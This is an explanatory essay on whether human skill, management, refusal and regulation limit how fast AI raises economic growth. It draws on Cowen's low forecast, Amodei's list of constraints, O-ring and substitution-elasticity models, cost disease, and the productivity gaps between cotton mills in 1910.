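# Human bottlenecks on AI-driven technological progress

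## What does it mean to say that people, not intelligence, limit progress?

At a 2024 conference on the study of progress, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the economist Tyler Cowen why artificial intelligence (AI) would not push economic growth to 20% a year or more. Cowen talked about slow industries, regulation and energy. When Patel asked him to be specific about the bottlenecks, Cowen answered, "Humans. Here they are," meaning the audience.

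A bottleneck is the input or stage whose slowness limits the whole process, so that improving the others helps little. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) gives the example of AI producing ten times as many good ideas for the drug industry. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps approving drugs at its old pace, few of the extra drugs reach patients. A human bottleneck lies in people's skill, management, coordination or willingness, or in rules that people keep in force.

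Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, expects AI to become extremely capable but the world to change slowly, and several other economists hold similar views. If they are right, the abilities of the newest model are a poor guide to how medicine or wages will change over the next ten years.

### Two kinds of takeoff

Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or effect. Ability and effect can grow at different rates, so it helps to have two terms. Research takeoff is the acceleration of AI capabilities inside the laboratories that build the systems. Economic takeoff is the acceleration of output and technology in the wider economy, which would eventually appear in growth statistics.

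Cowen's claim is about the economy, not the advance of AI itself. He said in The Free Press in August 2026 that when a friend asked him what could stop or significantly slow AI, he replied "Not much." The economists Moll and Imas (2026) make the same distinction in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* They think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening, but they call economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. Their baseline for advanced economies is 4–5%, at least double the usual US rate.

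*The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as writing that the Singularity, a name for runaway AI progress, has begun but is "wildly unevenly distributed". Aaronson doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again, but he still unloads the dishwasher.

So an AI laboratory doubling its pace isn't evidence against Cowen's view, nor can we conclude that AI has stalled because a hospital ignores it. People may slow the laboratories down too, but AI researchers are few, highly skilled and mostly eager to use the tools, so they don't represent the workforce as a whole.

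### Four claims about people

The claim that humans limit progress can mean several things, and Cowen moves among them. He told The Economist in 2025 that the stronger AI is, the more the weaknesses of other inputs hold back progress. His examples, which he repeated on his blog in *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, were energy, human stupidity, regulation, data and institutional sluggishness. Human stupidity, regulation and institutional sluggishness are different kinds of human limit, and energy and data do not appear to be human limits.

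People may lack the skill to use AI. In Sana's 2026 podcast interview *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen describes AI in companies as new software that hardly anyone knows how to work with. He points to the teams that Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring to teach businesses how to fit it into their work. He says that in most sectors, nobody yet knows enough to teach this.

A second possibility is that the people are able but their group is badly managed or coordinated. For example, a committee may decide nothing even if every member understands what AI could do for the organisation.

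People may also refuse a technology because they don't want it. The employee who hates AI and the voter who distrusts nuclear power don't necessarily lack skill or a competent boss.

People also keep rules that slow progress, sometimes long after anyone would choose to adopt them. In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado blames weak productivity in several large industries on land-use regulation, obstacles to energy and transport projects, and clinical trials. He reports that the cost of clinical trials has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, but he attributes most of that rise to dysfunction in the industry, so even this standard example of regulation slowing progress is partly an example of bad management.

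The four are worth separating because better AI affects each differently. A more capable system requires less skill from its user, and a system that does the whole job requires none. Better AI may also let a new firm replace a badly run one, although Cowen thinks that can take a generation. Refusal could well increase, since in the Sana interview he expects smarter AIs to make more people feel resentful and threatened. Rules stay the same until someone with authority changes them, however good the AI becomes.

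All four differ from limits of energy, hardware and physical experiment. A rough test is to imagine that everyone involved became able, well organised and willing overnight, and dropped every rule they could not defend. Permit queues would shrink, but cells in a dish would grow no faster and a chip factory would still take time to build. Energy is a mixed case. Cowen told Patel that AI on the scale Patel imagined would need far more power than the nuclear plants now under discussion could supply, and that most places won't build those plants. Part of that delay comes from engineering and part from reluctance. A sound argument about the engineering part would not support the claim that people limit progress.

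### Cowen's case

Cowen made the case twice, in the interview with Patel published in January 2025 and in the written version of 3 February. He starts with the make-up of the US economy, of which government consumption is about 18%, healthcare almost 20% and education 6 or 7%. Adding the nonprofit sector, whose share he did not know, he gets to about half. He called the numbers guesses, and the categories overlap (a state university is both government and education). In all these sectors, an organisation that fails to use AI does not promptly disappear. Cowen thought replacing such organisations would take something like 30 years. Meanwhile the slow sectors tend to take a growing share of spending, which economists call cost disease, so they hold back average growth more and more.

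This step alone doesn't lead to a low forecast. If half the economy grows at 2% and the other half at 10%, the total grows at 6% in the first year. For the total to grow at only 2.5%, Cowen's forecast, the fast half has to grow at just 3%. So he needs to explain why even the willing half will speed up so little.

Cowen's reason is that other inputs become scarce. Patel had objected that cost disease depends on a limited supply of workers, whereas AI could give every barbershop a thousand times the staff. Cowen answered that the point is more general. If production needs five inputs and one of them, intelligence, becomes abundant, the other four limit output, and each further unit of intelligence is worth less than the last. In the written version he adds a harsher form, the O-ring model, in which the worst performer sets the level for the whole team. He thinks people will soon be the worst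 performers on teams that include AIs. He told his readers that they were not smart enough to notice directly how much better a future model, "o5", would be than OpenAI's o3.

He gave water as an existing example. Most of sub-Saharan Africa still lacks a reliable supply of clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide one is not scarce. He said rich countries are in the same position in other ways, more than they like to think. The example shows that a solution can exist for a very long time without reaching the people who need it, but people's failings may not be the whole explanation. Pipes cost money, and income per head is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa, compared with about $75,000 in the United States.

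Patel then brought up the scarcity of very clever workers. If one American worker in a thousand is a genius, the country has about 164,000 of them, and AI could supply a thousand times as many. Cowen replied that wages rise surprisingly little with IQ. He said that very successful people score eight or nine out of ten on many traits at once and are also very determined, and that this combination is scarce. This may be right within the human range, but it is a weak guide to systems far outside it. Cowen partly concedes this in the written version, where he falls back on the O-ring model for such systems.

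Cowen suggested that Patel sit down with the people planning the use of AI in the curriculum at a mid-tier state university. He said they would write a report, and it would "sound like GPT-4". He also suggested that any AI specialist who remained unconvinced attend a meeting of the Faculty Senate. These are joking anecdotes, but they illustrate the coordination claim better than anything else he says, because nobody thinks a cleverer report would have helped.

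Cowen also expects opposition to grow once AI visibly changes the world. He thinks most of it will come from people who accept that AI has benefits but object that they raised their children for a different kind of life. He foresees "a massive fight" but says he has no prediction of how it will go, and he doesn't put a number on this risk.

The remaining arguments have little to do with people as such. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread. Growth in North America has stayed close to 2% in most years since 1600, for reasons Cowen admits he can't model. When he wrote, market prices did not imply a rapid transformation.

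On this basis, Cowen estimates that AI will add about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, though he calls the figure "very much a guess". A drug that would have taken 20 years might arrive in 10, but it would still go through the same trials and the same regulator at the end. Cowen told Patel that over 30 or 40 years the extra growth makes an enormous difference and transforms the entire world.

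An economy that grows at 2.5% instead of 2% is about 16% larger after 30 years and about 22% larger after 40, which is a modest difference. Cowen's later explanation, in the Sana interview, is that growth statistics handle radical novelty badly. When a cure for pancreatic cancer appears, its price falls from infinity to a finite sum, and statisticians have no sensible way to express that as a growth rate. His half-point figure is therefore a forecast of measured output, not an estimate of technological progress, and he expects technology and daily life to change much more over the decades.

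### The estimate in 2026

Cowen's growth estimate did not change after January 2025, even though AI advanced a long way. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports a May 2026 keynote in which Cowen again put growth at 2.5% instead of 2%, and said that 40% to 50% of US output would be "very slow to adjust". In the Sana interview, the host, Joel Hellermark, asked what would make him raise his estimate of AI's boost to growth to two percentage points or more. Cowen said he would update immediately if he saw inefficient institutions rushing to build AI into their work, which he thought was logically possible but highly unlikely.

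Two years of progress in AI have left Cowen's forecast of its effects unchanged, which is a little uncomfortable. We should expect this if his theory is right, since he holds that "the quality of AI is not the bottleneck". Better models therefore can't be evidence against the theory, and the evidence has to come from hospitals, universities and government offices.

By then he had a historical precedent. He told Sana that better software and inventory management raised US productivity growth by about half a point between 1995 and 1998, so a gain of that size is possible, and that human adoption will keep AI's effect close to that. The same period can support a higher figure. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) credits the spread of broadband with about one percentage point of extra US growth in the late 1990s, when total growth was around 5%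 a year. The first figure measures productivity and the second measures output, but half a point looks more like the low end of the gains from that boom than a ceiling.

Cowen's forecast is low compared with others. The Bennett School of Public Policy piece lists three scenarios that Anthropic published in 2026: "modest", with growth of 2.4% a year, "substantial", with 5.4%, and "extreme", with 15.4%. Cowen's 2.5% is close to the modest case. Moll and Imas share his doubts about explosive growth, but their figure is roughly twice his, so someone can believe in bottlenecks and still expect more than half a point of extra growth.

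### Amodei's list

Dario Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, takes a middle position and uses much the same economics. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has an interest in the answer, asks what would happen in the 5 to 10 years after "powerful AI" arrives. By this he means millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He rejects the idea that such a system would transform the world in seconds or days, because hardware and experiments take time. He finds it equally implausible that social obstacles or missing data would keep it from contributing much.

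Economists speak of the marginal return to labour or capital, meaning what one more unit adds when everything else stays as it is. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei wants people to ask the same question about intelligence, and he lists five things that limit what it can do:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to follow one another, so a cancer cure may have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
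- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than today's computers can.
- Constraints from humans. These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. He thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
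- Physical laws, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy that computation requires.

Only one entry names people, though he also counts communication with people among the slow parts of the outside world.

Amodei and Cowen agree on the basic frame but differ over how long the constraints last. Amodei expects intelligence to be heavily constrained at first and then to find ways around the obstacles. It might replace animal experiments with lab-dish experiments, improve the system of clinical trials, or help set up jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. He is less confident about economic growth than about invention, because the economy involves so many human constraints. He also observes that individuals who object to a new technology mostly adopt it in the end, while the technologies that opponents do hold back, above all nuclear power, depend on collective political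 decisions. If so, private reluctance matters less than Cowen suggests, and rules matter more.

Despite the essay's caution, Amodei is much more optimistic about growth than Cowen. Moll and Imas report that in February 2026 Amodei said AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year.

### Patel's objections

Patel repeatedly argued that capable AI amounts to more people. If the world added a billion or ten billion workers, all as clever and conscientious as anyone alive, he thought growth would surely jump. The growth economist Chad Jones has a model in which population is the main input, and Patel read it as implying that a tenfold rise in population would make growth explode. Patel also pointed out that people who study progress, including Cowen, think better-run science funding would raise growth noticeably. He thought it would be strange if ten billion excellent workers raised growth less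 than a reform of the National Institutes of Health.

Cowen replied that most inputs have diminishing returns, and that the new workers would face the same regulation and energy shortages as everyone else. He rejected Jones's model as too dependent on a single factor. He said that the world's effective population had grown enormously, yet most fields had become less innovative until recently, whereas Renaissance Florence produced its achievements with about 60,000 people. Patel then asked whether a world with a tenth of today's population could sustain today's economy. Cowen said it could not, because shrinking an organisation can destroy it, even though growing it does not increase its output proportionally.

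Cowen presented this asymmetry as a lesson of macroeconomics but offered little support for it beyond the remark that companies and nonprofits often implode when they shrink. His argument depends on it, because he has to explain why having eight billion people instead of 800 million matters so much when the next tenfold increase would matter so little. Jones's more recent work is closer to Cowen's view than Patel's use of Jones would suggest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links, since people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. But this implies that the large gains will arrive late, once those links are gone, and gives no reason to expect half a point a year to be the permanent result.

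Patel's second objection was that China grew at about 10% a year for decades after Deng Xiaoping took power, and in some years at 15%. He asked where the bottlenecks were then. Cowen answered that China started at around $200 per person and is still a middle-income country, only a little ahead of Mexico. He added that growth during the Industrial Revolution, perhaps the most important event in history, was typically about 1.5% a year.

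It is fair to reply that China started from a low base, since a poor country can copy technology that richer ones have already developed. But that doesn't show that people can't adjust quickly. Hundreds of millions of Chinese people changed their work and way of life within a generation, under institutions that were far from ideal. This counts against the broadest version of the claim that people limit progress, though it doesn't show what a country already at the frontier could do.

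Patel came closest to catching Cowen in an inconsistency when he noticed that two of his arguments seemed to conflict. Cowen had dismissed population models because progress depends on the quality of the best people and institutions, but he had opened by arguing that improving the best parts achieves little because the worst parts hold everything back. "You're one of our best people, right?" Cowen replied. "You're frustrated by all kinds of things." He then moved on to clean water.

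The two statements can both be true. New ideas may depend on a few outstanding people while the use of those ideas depends on everybody else, which roughly matches the distinction between research takeoff and economic takeoff. But reconciling the statements this way weakens Cowen's argument. If outstanding people set the pace of ideas, and AI supplies outstanding minds in bulk, then ideas should speed up a great deal. Cowen's defence was that success takes a combination of traits, but when Patel said the AIs would have the other traits as well, Cowen agreed that they would be both smart and conscientious. After that concession, the link between IQ and wages adds little to his argument, which then depends on institutions, permission and energy.

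### Does the argument assume that AI stays weak?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, wrote in response to the interview that the discussion made sense to him only if AI never advances much beyond its current form. He considers an extra half point of growth a reasonable guess in that case, but not if AI exceeds people at nearly everything. He also argues that some of Cowen's own expectations imply more growth than Cowen allows. For example, Cowen expects an energy shortage, and Mowshowitz says an economy that runs short of power because of AI must have grown a lot first. He also accuses Cowen of a "lump of intelligence" fallacy, by analogy with the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work.

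Cowen has a decent answer to the charge of fallacy. He argues that each extra unit of intelligence is worth less while other inputs stay scarce, not that demand for intelligence is fixed. How much less is an empirical matter. He also denies the main charge, writing in February 2025 that none of his views rests on pessimism about what the models can do. He told Patel that he trusts AI experts on AI and scholars of technology diffusion on how fast the world adopts new technologies.

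That rule has a gap because scholars of diffusion have studied technologies such as electricity and the printing press, which people had to install and operate. They have no record of a technology that could install itself. Argument alone seems unlikely to settle the matter. According to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), the two groups stay far apart even when they have an incentive to find common ground, perhaps because they begin from different beliefs about something other than AI.

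In the Sana interview, Hellermark suggested to Cowen that his forecast assumes a human bottleneck in every domain, which is the assumption Mowshowitz had been trying to identify. "That's right," said Cowen. His forecast is therefore compatible with strong AI, but only if AI rarely replaces all the people in a process. He grants that call centres will be much more fully automated in less than ten years. But he expects people to remain involved in most of the economy for another 20 or 30 years, because somebody has to persuade, do physical work, carry legal liability and deal with politics.

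## How can one slow input hold back all the rest?

Suppose a new technology needs four years of research and then six years of trials and adoption. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the four years shrink to about five months and the total falls from ten years to 6.4. Even if the research took no time, the technology would take six years to arrive.

If research takes R years, everything afterwards takes D years, and AI speeds up research by a factor of k, the total is R/k + D years. As k grows, the total approaches D. The same speedup saves more time when applied to the slower stage. If research takes four years and trials and adoption take six, making trials and adoption twice as fast saves three years, almost as much as the 3.6 years saved by making research ten times faster.

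This calculation covers how long a single technology takes, which is separate from how many technologies arrive each year. If drugs can go through trials side by side, ten times as many good candidates will eventually mean ten times as many approved drugs, though each one still takes six years. If the regulator can review only a fixed number each year, the extra candidates wait in a queue, as in Cowen's example of the FDA. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but a trial that has to follow patients for five years would still take that long.

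### Steps that multiply

Unlike delays, which add up, mistakes can multiply. Cowen's O-ring argument comes from Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components but exploded because cold weather at launch made one kind, the O-rings, malfunction.

Kremer gives each worker a quality q, the fraction of the product's full value that survives that worker's step on average. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the step perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise ruins the product, or someone who always costs it 5% of its value. Leaving aside capital and scale, expected output is the product of all the qualities:

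y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

In a ten-step process where the quality of the result is the product of the quality of each step, ten steps at 0.99 give a result of 0.90. If a person does one of those steps at 0.70, the result drops to 0.64. Raising the other nine steps to 1.00 would then bring the result only to 0.70, whereas raising the person's step to 0.80 would bring it to 0.73.

Cowen's version, in which the worst performer sets the level for the whole team, goes a little further than Kremer's model, where a 1% improvement in any step raises output by 1%. The human step matters most in this example because it has the most room to improve, while the steps at 0.99 have almost none. If every step were poor, better AI in nine of them would raise output a great deal.

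In Kremer's model, skilled workers also end up at the same firms. Good work in one step is worth more when the other steps go well, so firms with skilled workers in most positions bid the most for a skilled worker to fill the remaining one. If AI did nine steps out of ten almost perfectly, firms would presumably compete hard for the few people who do the tenth well. Leading firms might escape the bottleneck by hiring these people, but there wouldn't be enough of them for every firm.

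All this depends on Kremer's explicit assumption that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the work of one good one. But some steps can be repeated. If a step succeeds 70% of the time, and someone notices the failures and can easily try again, then two independent attempts succeed at least once 91% of the time. So the O-ring model fits best where mistakes stay hidden until the end or where nobody gets a second try, as with a shuttle launch.

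When the stages of production happen in a fixed order, Kremer's model puts the best workers at the end, because a mistake there destroys more finished work. His example is Rembrandt, whose assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of the figure before he painted the face and hands. A firm that uses AI for the early stages and keeps people for final approval puts those people where their mistakes destroy the most work.

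### Deriving the ceiling

The O-ring model describes the quality of one product. For quantities across a whole economy, economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs must be used in a fixed ratio, such as one driver per lorry. Below one, the inputs are complements, and output depends mostly on the scarcer one. If the elasticity is infinite, the inputs are interchangeable.

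The usual formula keeps this elasticity, s, constant. If output depends on many equally important tasks, and y is the amount done of each, then

Y = [average of y^((s−1)/s)]^(s/(s−1))

When s is below one, the exponent (s−1)/s is negative, so a task's term shrinks to zero as its quantity grows without limit. The task then no longer holds back output, but it can't make up for a shortage of any other task.

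The ceiling on what automation can achieve follows in a few lines. Start with people doing every task in the amount 1, so that total output is also 1. Machines then take over a share a of the tasks and do them without limit, so those tasks contribute zero. The remaining share, 1 − a, still contributes 1 per task, and the average is 1 − a. If the displaced people do nothing else, output is

Y = (1 − a)^(−s/(1−s))

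Now suppose that the displaced people all move to the remaining tasks and do them as well as the people already there. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − a) times as much labour, and total output rises by the same factor:

Y = (1 − a)^(−1/(1−s))

With 90% of tasks automated and an elasticity of 0.5, output can rise at most tenfold if people stay in their current tasks and a hundredfold if they move to the tasks that aren't automated. The table gives the maximum output for other cases, as a multiple of the original output.

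| Share of tasks automated | s = 0.3, people stay | s = 0.3, people move | s = 0.5, people stay | s = 0.5, people move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

How much the remaining human work limits progress depends heavily on whether the people AI replaces elsewhere can do it. If AI can do programming and accounting but not nursing and electrical wiring, former programmers have to retrain, and many will be bad at the new job or unwilling to do it. If the remaining work needs a rare talent, hardly any of them can switch to it.

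These ceilings limit the level of output, and even a low ceiling can allow fast growth for a long time. An economy that takes 30 years to grow tenfold grows at 8% a year. Even the 2.7-fold gain in the table, spread over 30 years, comes to about 3.3% a year, before counting any other source of growth. But the calculation starts from an economy where people do everything. Machines already do a large share of today's tasks, so less of the gain is still to come. The calculation also assumes that machines are unlimitedly productive, which is generous. With an elasticity of 0.5, 90% of tasks automated and nobody moving to the remaining tasks, machines that do ten times as much as people raise output 5.3-fold, about half of the ceiling.

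### Cost disease

The same mathematics explains cost disease, which the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. A barber cuts hair about as fast as barbers did in 1960, but has to earn enough not to leave for a better-paid job. As other industries become more productive and wages rise, haircuts become expensive compared with televisions. People still want haircuts, so more of their money goes to barbers.

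The 2023 Gradient essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes an economy with only two sectors, writing think-pieces and constructing buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but does not speed up construction, the economy may only double in size. The formula above gives almost exactly this result when the two sectors start out equal, the elasticity is 0.5 and no writers become builders.

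Cost disease gradually slows the economy imagined earlier, in which one half grows at 10% a year and the other at 2%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the fast half's share of the economy shrinks every year, and total growth falls from 6% to about 3.4% after 20 years and 2.4% after 40. Growth takes about 36 years to fall to Cowen's 2.5%, so cost disease can support his forecast for the 2060s but not for the next decade.

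Computers have already followed this pattern. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Chad Jones as observing that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, though its owner is not 100 million times more productive. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, reports that the share of US private-sector income going to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%. The price of computing fell so far that businesses now buy much more of it with a smaller share of income, as an elasticity below one predicts.

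Research has slow steps too. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Chad Jones applied Baumol's idea to automation, including the automation of research. They concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In their model, growth can explode if AI does every task in producing both goods and ideas, but an essential research task that stays slow can prevent this, however well AI does the others. The Gradient gives the example of research that consists of summarising papers and pipetting fluids. AI can summarise the entire literature in an afternoon, but new findings still depend on somebody doing the pipetting.

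The pipetting example also shows that the bottleneck in these models may be a limit of the machines rather than a human failing. People keep a task because machines can't yet do it cheaply. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) assumes that physical work needs ten million times as much computing as mental work. In its worked example, AI automates mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. The inputs are rough guesses, but in a model like this better AI and robots remove the bottleneck, so Cowen's claim that the quality of AI is not the bottleneck needs other support.

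### Weak links in the American economy

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much weak links have mattered in practice. In their model, either people or machines can do any given task, and a firm switches to machines once they become cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. They base that number on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, most of which find values between 0.3 and 0.7. Those values include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

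Their simplest examples give small gains. Software is about 2% of US GDP, and unlimited productivity in everything software now does would raise GDP by less than 1% at an elasticity of 0.3, or by 2% at 0.5. If AI did half of all paid labour, worth a third of GDP, with unlimited productivity, GDP would rise by less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3.

But these examples use the upper limit on gains when workers don't change jobs. If the displaced half of the workforce could do the other half's jobs equally well, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. That is more than twice the gain in these examples, though still modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

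To measure how many tasks machines had taken over, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti then calculated what would have happened if machines had improved as they did but taken over no new tasks after 1950. At least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, would not have happened.

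This result suggests that better machines achieve little if they keep doing the same jobs, and that most of the benefit comes from giving them new ones. However, the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates of the pace of automation. Based on those estimates, machines improved at their tasks by at least 3.6 percentage points a year more than people did at theirs. If the true pace was half of what ChatGPT reported, that lower bound falls to 0.1 points.

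Jones and Tonetti use the model to simulate the future twice. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In this second simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible in a real economy, and the simulation also starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate. Jones and Tonetti regard the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

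Workers in these simulations can move between tasks, so the slow acceleration in the private-business case doesn't come from assuming that they can't. In that case, whether people keep 3% of tasks for ever also makes almost no difference for 75 years. It matters enormously in the long run, because growth with permanently human tasks eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5% a year. A debate about AI in the 2030s should therefore focus mostly on how quickly machines take over the other tasks, rather than on whether some work will always need a human.

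### Getting past the slow step

People may also get better at the work they keep. The earlier example assumed that the human step had a quality of 0.70 whatever happened to the other nine. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb drop that assumption in *O-Ring Automation*. In their model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker spends more time on the others. One example Gans gives in Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* is a radiologist who no longer does routine triage and can spend that time on difficult diagnoses.

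If one person used to do all ten steps, handing nine to a perfect machine might raise the quality of the tenth from 0.70 to 0.90. The result would then be 0.90 instead of 0.70. The higher ceiling in the table also comes from giving each remaining task more labour, but here the worker moves between tasks within a job. A firm therefore can't judge automation one task at a time, because each machine changes the value of the next. Gans and Goldfarb find that a firm may have to automate several tasks together for the change to be profitable.

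More time doesn't improve every kind of work, though. A surgeon may operate better with fewer forms to fill in, but Cowen's Faculty Senate probably wouldn't decide faster with an extra afternoon. Giving up tasks can also make people worse at the ones they keep. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes jobs in which doing one task keeps a worker good at related ones. Automating the first few tasks in such a group adds little or nothing, because workers still do some of them to stay in practice. The larger gain comes when machines take over the rest. So a small effect from an office's first AI tools is weak evidence about the effect of later ones.

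*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) challenges the weak-links forecast more directly. In its model, advances in one field of research help other fields, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the diminishing returns from ideas getting harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI automates all software research and just 5% of research in other fields. According to the paper, bottlenecks don't overturn this result if automation advances fast enough.

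In the ceiling formula, the ceiling rises as the share of tasks that need people shrinks, so fast enough automation can overcome a bottleneck. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this share has fallen by 1.7% a year in US private business since 1950. With an elasticity of 0.3, and if workers move to the tasks that still need them, that raises the ceiling by about 2.4% a year. If the share halved every year instead, the ceiling would rise 2.7-fold annually. People would always do some essential work, but they would hold growth back very little.

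The two papers therefore mostly agree on the logic but differ on how fast automation will proceed. Jones and Tonetti base its speed on the past, though growth also explodes in their faster simulation. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI can automate the remaining tasks at an unprecedented pace. Their result is more convincing for software research, where the tasks are already done on a computer, than for hospitals or building sites. People would have to use the new ideas for any of the explosive growth to reach the wider economy.

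Fast automation may not be enough even inside the laboratories. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) derives the same ceiling for AI research when researchers can move between tasks. It separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research AI produces with a given amount of computing. Greater capability raises the ceiling, but if hardware stays fixed, automating more tasks also spreads it more thinly, so efficiency has to improve as well. Tadepalli gives about even odds of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates with no growth in hardware or human researchers.

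The bottleneck may also be weaker than any of these models suggest, because people find substitutes. Jones's earlier paper *Intermediate Goods and Weak Links* notes that the effects of complementarity are often smaller than expected, since the many ways to substitute partly offset them. A firm that can't find an electrician this week has no substitute, but over ten years it can redesign the building to need less wiring. An elasticity estimated from past data may not hold when AI gives everybody a strong reason to redesign the work, and nobody has data on that yet.

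### People who can say no

In all of these growth models, labour is just an input that improves slowly. A firm in Jones and Tonetti's model replaces a worker as soon as a machine becomes cheaper, without waiting for a licence or negotiating with a union. In Kremer's model, workers supply the same amount of labour at any wage. Of the four human limits that Cowen treats as one, the models represent lack of skill quite well but mostly leave out bad management, refusal and rules.

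Models in which cost alone decides who does a task probably overestimate how quickly firms automate. The Gradient mentions train drivers on the London Underground, who earn close to twice the national median although the technology to replace them, at least in part, has existed for decades. Such models can't explain why these jobs persist at that pay.

The ceiling formula can account for refusal if we let a stand for the share of tasks that people allow AI to do. If the law reserves 10% of tasks for humans, the 90% row of the table applies however capable AI becomes. This matters for the argument of Davidson and colleagues, because automation can't overcome a bottleneck that the law keeps in place. Refusal has an even greater effect in the O-ring model. If a regulator rejects a drug, that step has a quality of zero, and the other nine steps can't compensate.

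Some economic models of automation now include workers' preferences. In *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (2025), Quitzé Valenzuela-Stookey studies a firm that doesn't know which tasks its workers like. When this lack of information is a small problem, automating one task makes the others cheaper, but when it is a large one, the effect can reverse. In *But I Like Doing This!* (2026), Gans considers workers who choose to spend extra time on tasks they enjoy. An employer may then automate an enjoyable task partly to stop people from spending too long on it. The workers in these models can disrupt a manager's plans, but they have no vote or professional association and can't keep AI out of an entire occupation.

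## Do less skilled workers and poor management slow technology down?

In 1910 an English cotton worker looked after about four times as many machines as a worker in India or China, although mills in all three countries used much the same equipment, most of it British. Cases like this, in which different people use the same technology, are the best available test of the claim that a lack of competence holds technology back.

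### The same machines in different countries

*Why Isn't the Whole World Developed?* (Clark, 1987) examines why Britain, despite its high wages, still accounted for 81% of the world's net exports of cotton yarn and cloth in 1911, 140 years after its first modern spinning mill opened. English mill workers earned $5.00 for a 55-hour week and Chinese workers $0.54, and wages made up about 62% of the cost of turning cotton into cloth in England. Machinery cost more abroad, but not nearly enough to cancel the advantage of low wages. Clark calculated that a Chinese mill staffed like an English one would have had about half the manufacturing costs and a 22% return on capital, compared with 8% in England.

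This is because mills in low-wage countries employed many more people per machine. To compare countries, Clark counted a loom as one unit and a spindle as about a hundredth of a unit, based on the labour each needed in Britain. The last column of the table shows what a mill paid in weekly wages to tend as many machines as one English worker handled.

| Region | Weekly wage | Looms (or equivalent) per worker | Cost of one English worker's load |
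|---|---|---|---|
| New England | $8.80 | 2.97 | $6.04 |
| England | $5.00 | 2.04 | $5.00 |
| Germany | $3.80 | 1.28 | $6.06 |
| Italy | $2.40 | 0.88 | $5.56 |
| Japan | $0.80 | 0.53 | $3.08 |
| India | $0.78 | 0.50 | $3.18 |
| China | $0.54 | 0.48 | $2.30 |

German workers earned about three-quarters of the English wage, but German labour was more expensive once wages were adjusted for how much work each worker did. After this adjustment, only India, Japan and China should have been able to compete with Britain in open markets, and they were the only countries that did. Equipment explains part of the gap in work done per worker, since North American mills had many automatic looms. But when Clark compared workers on the same types of machine, those in New England still tended about 4.6 times as many machines as those in China.

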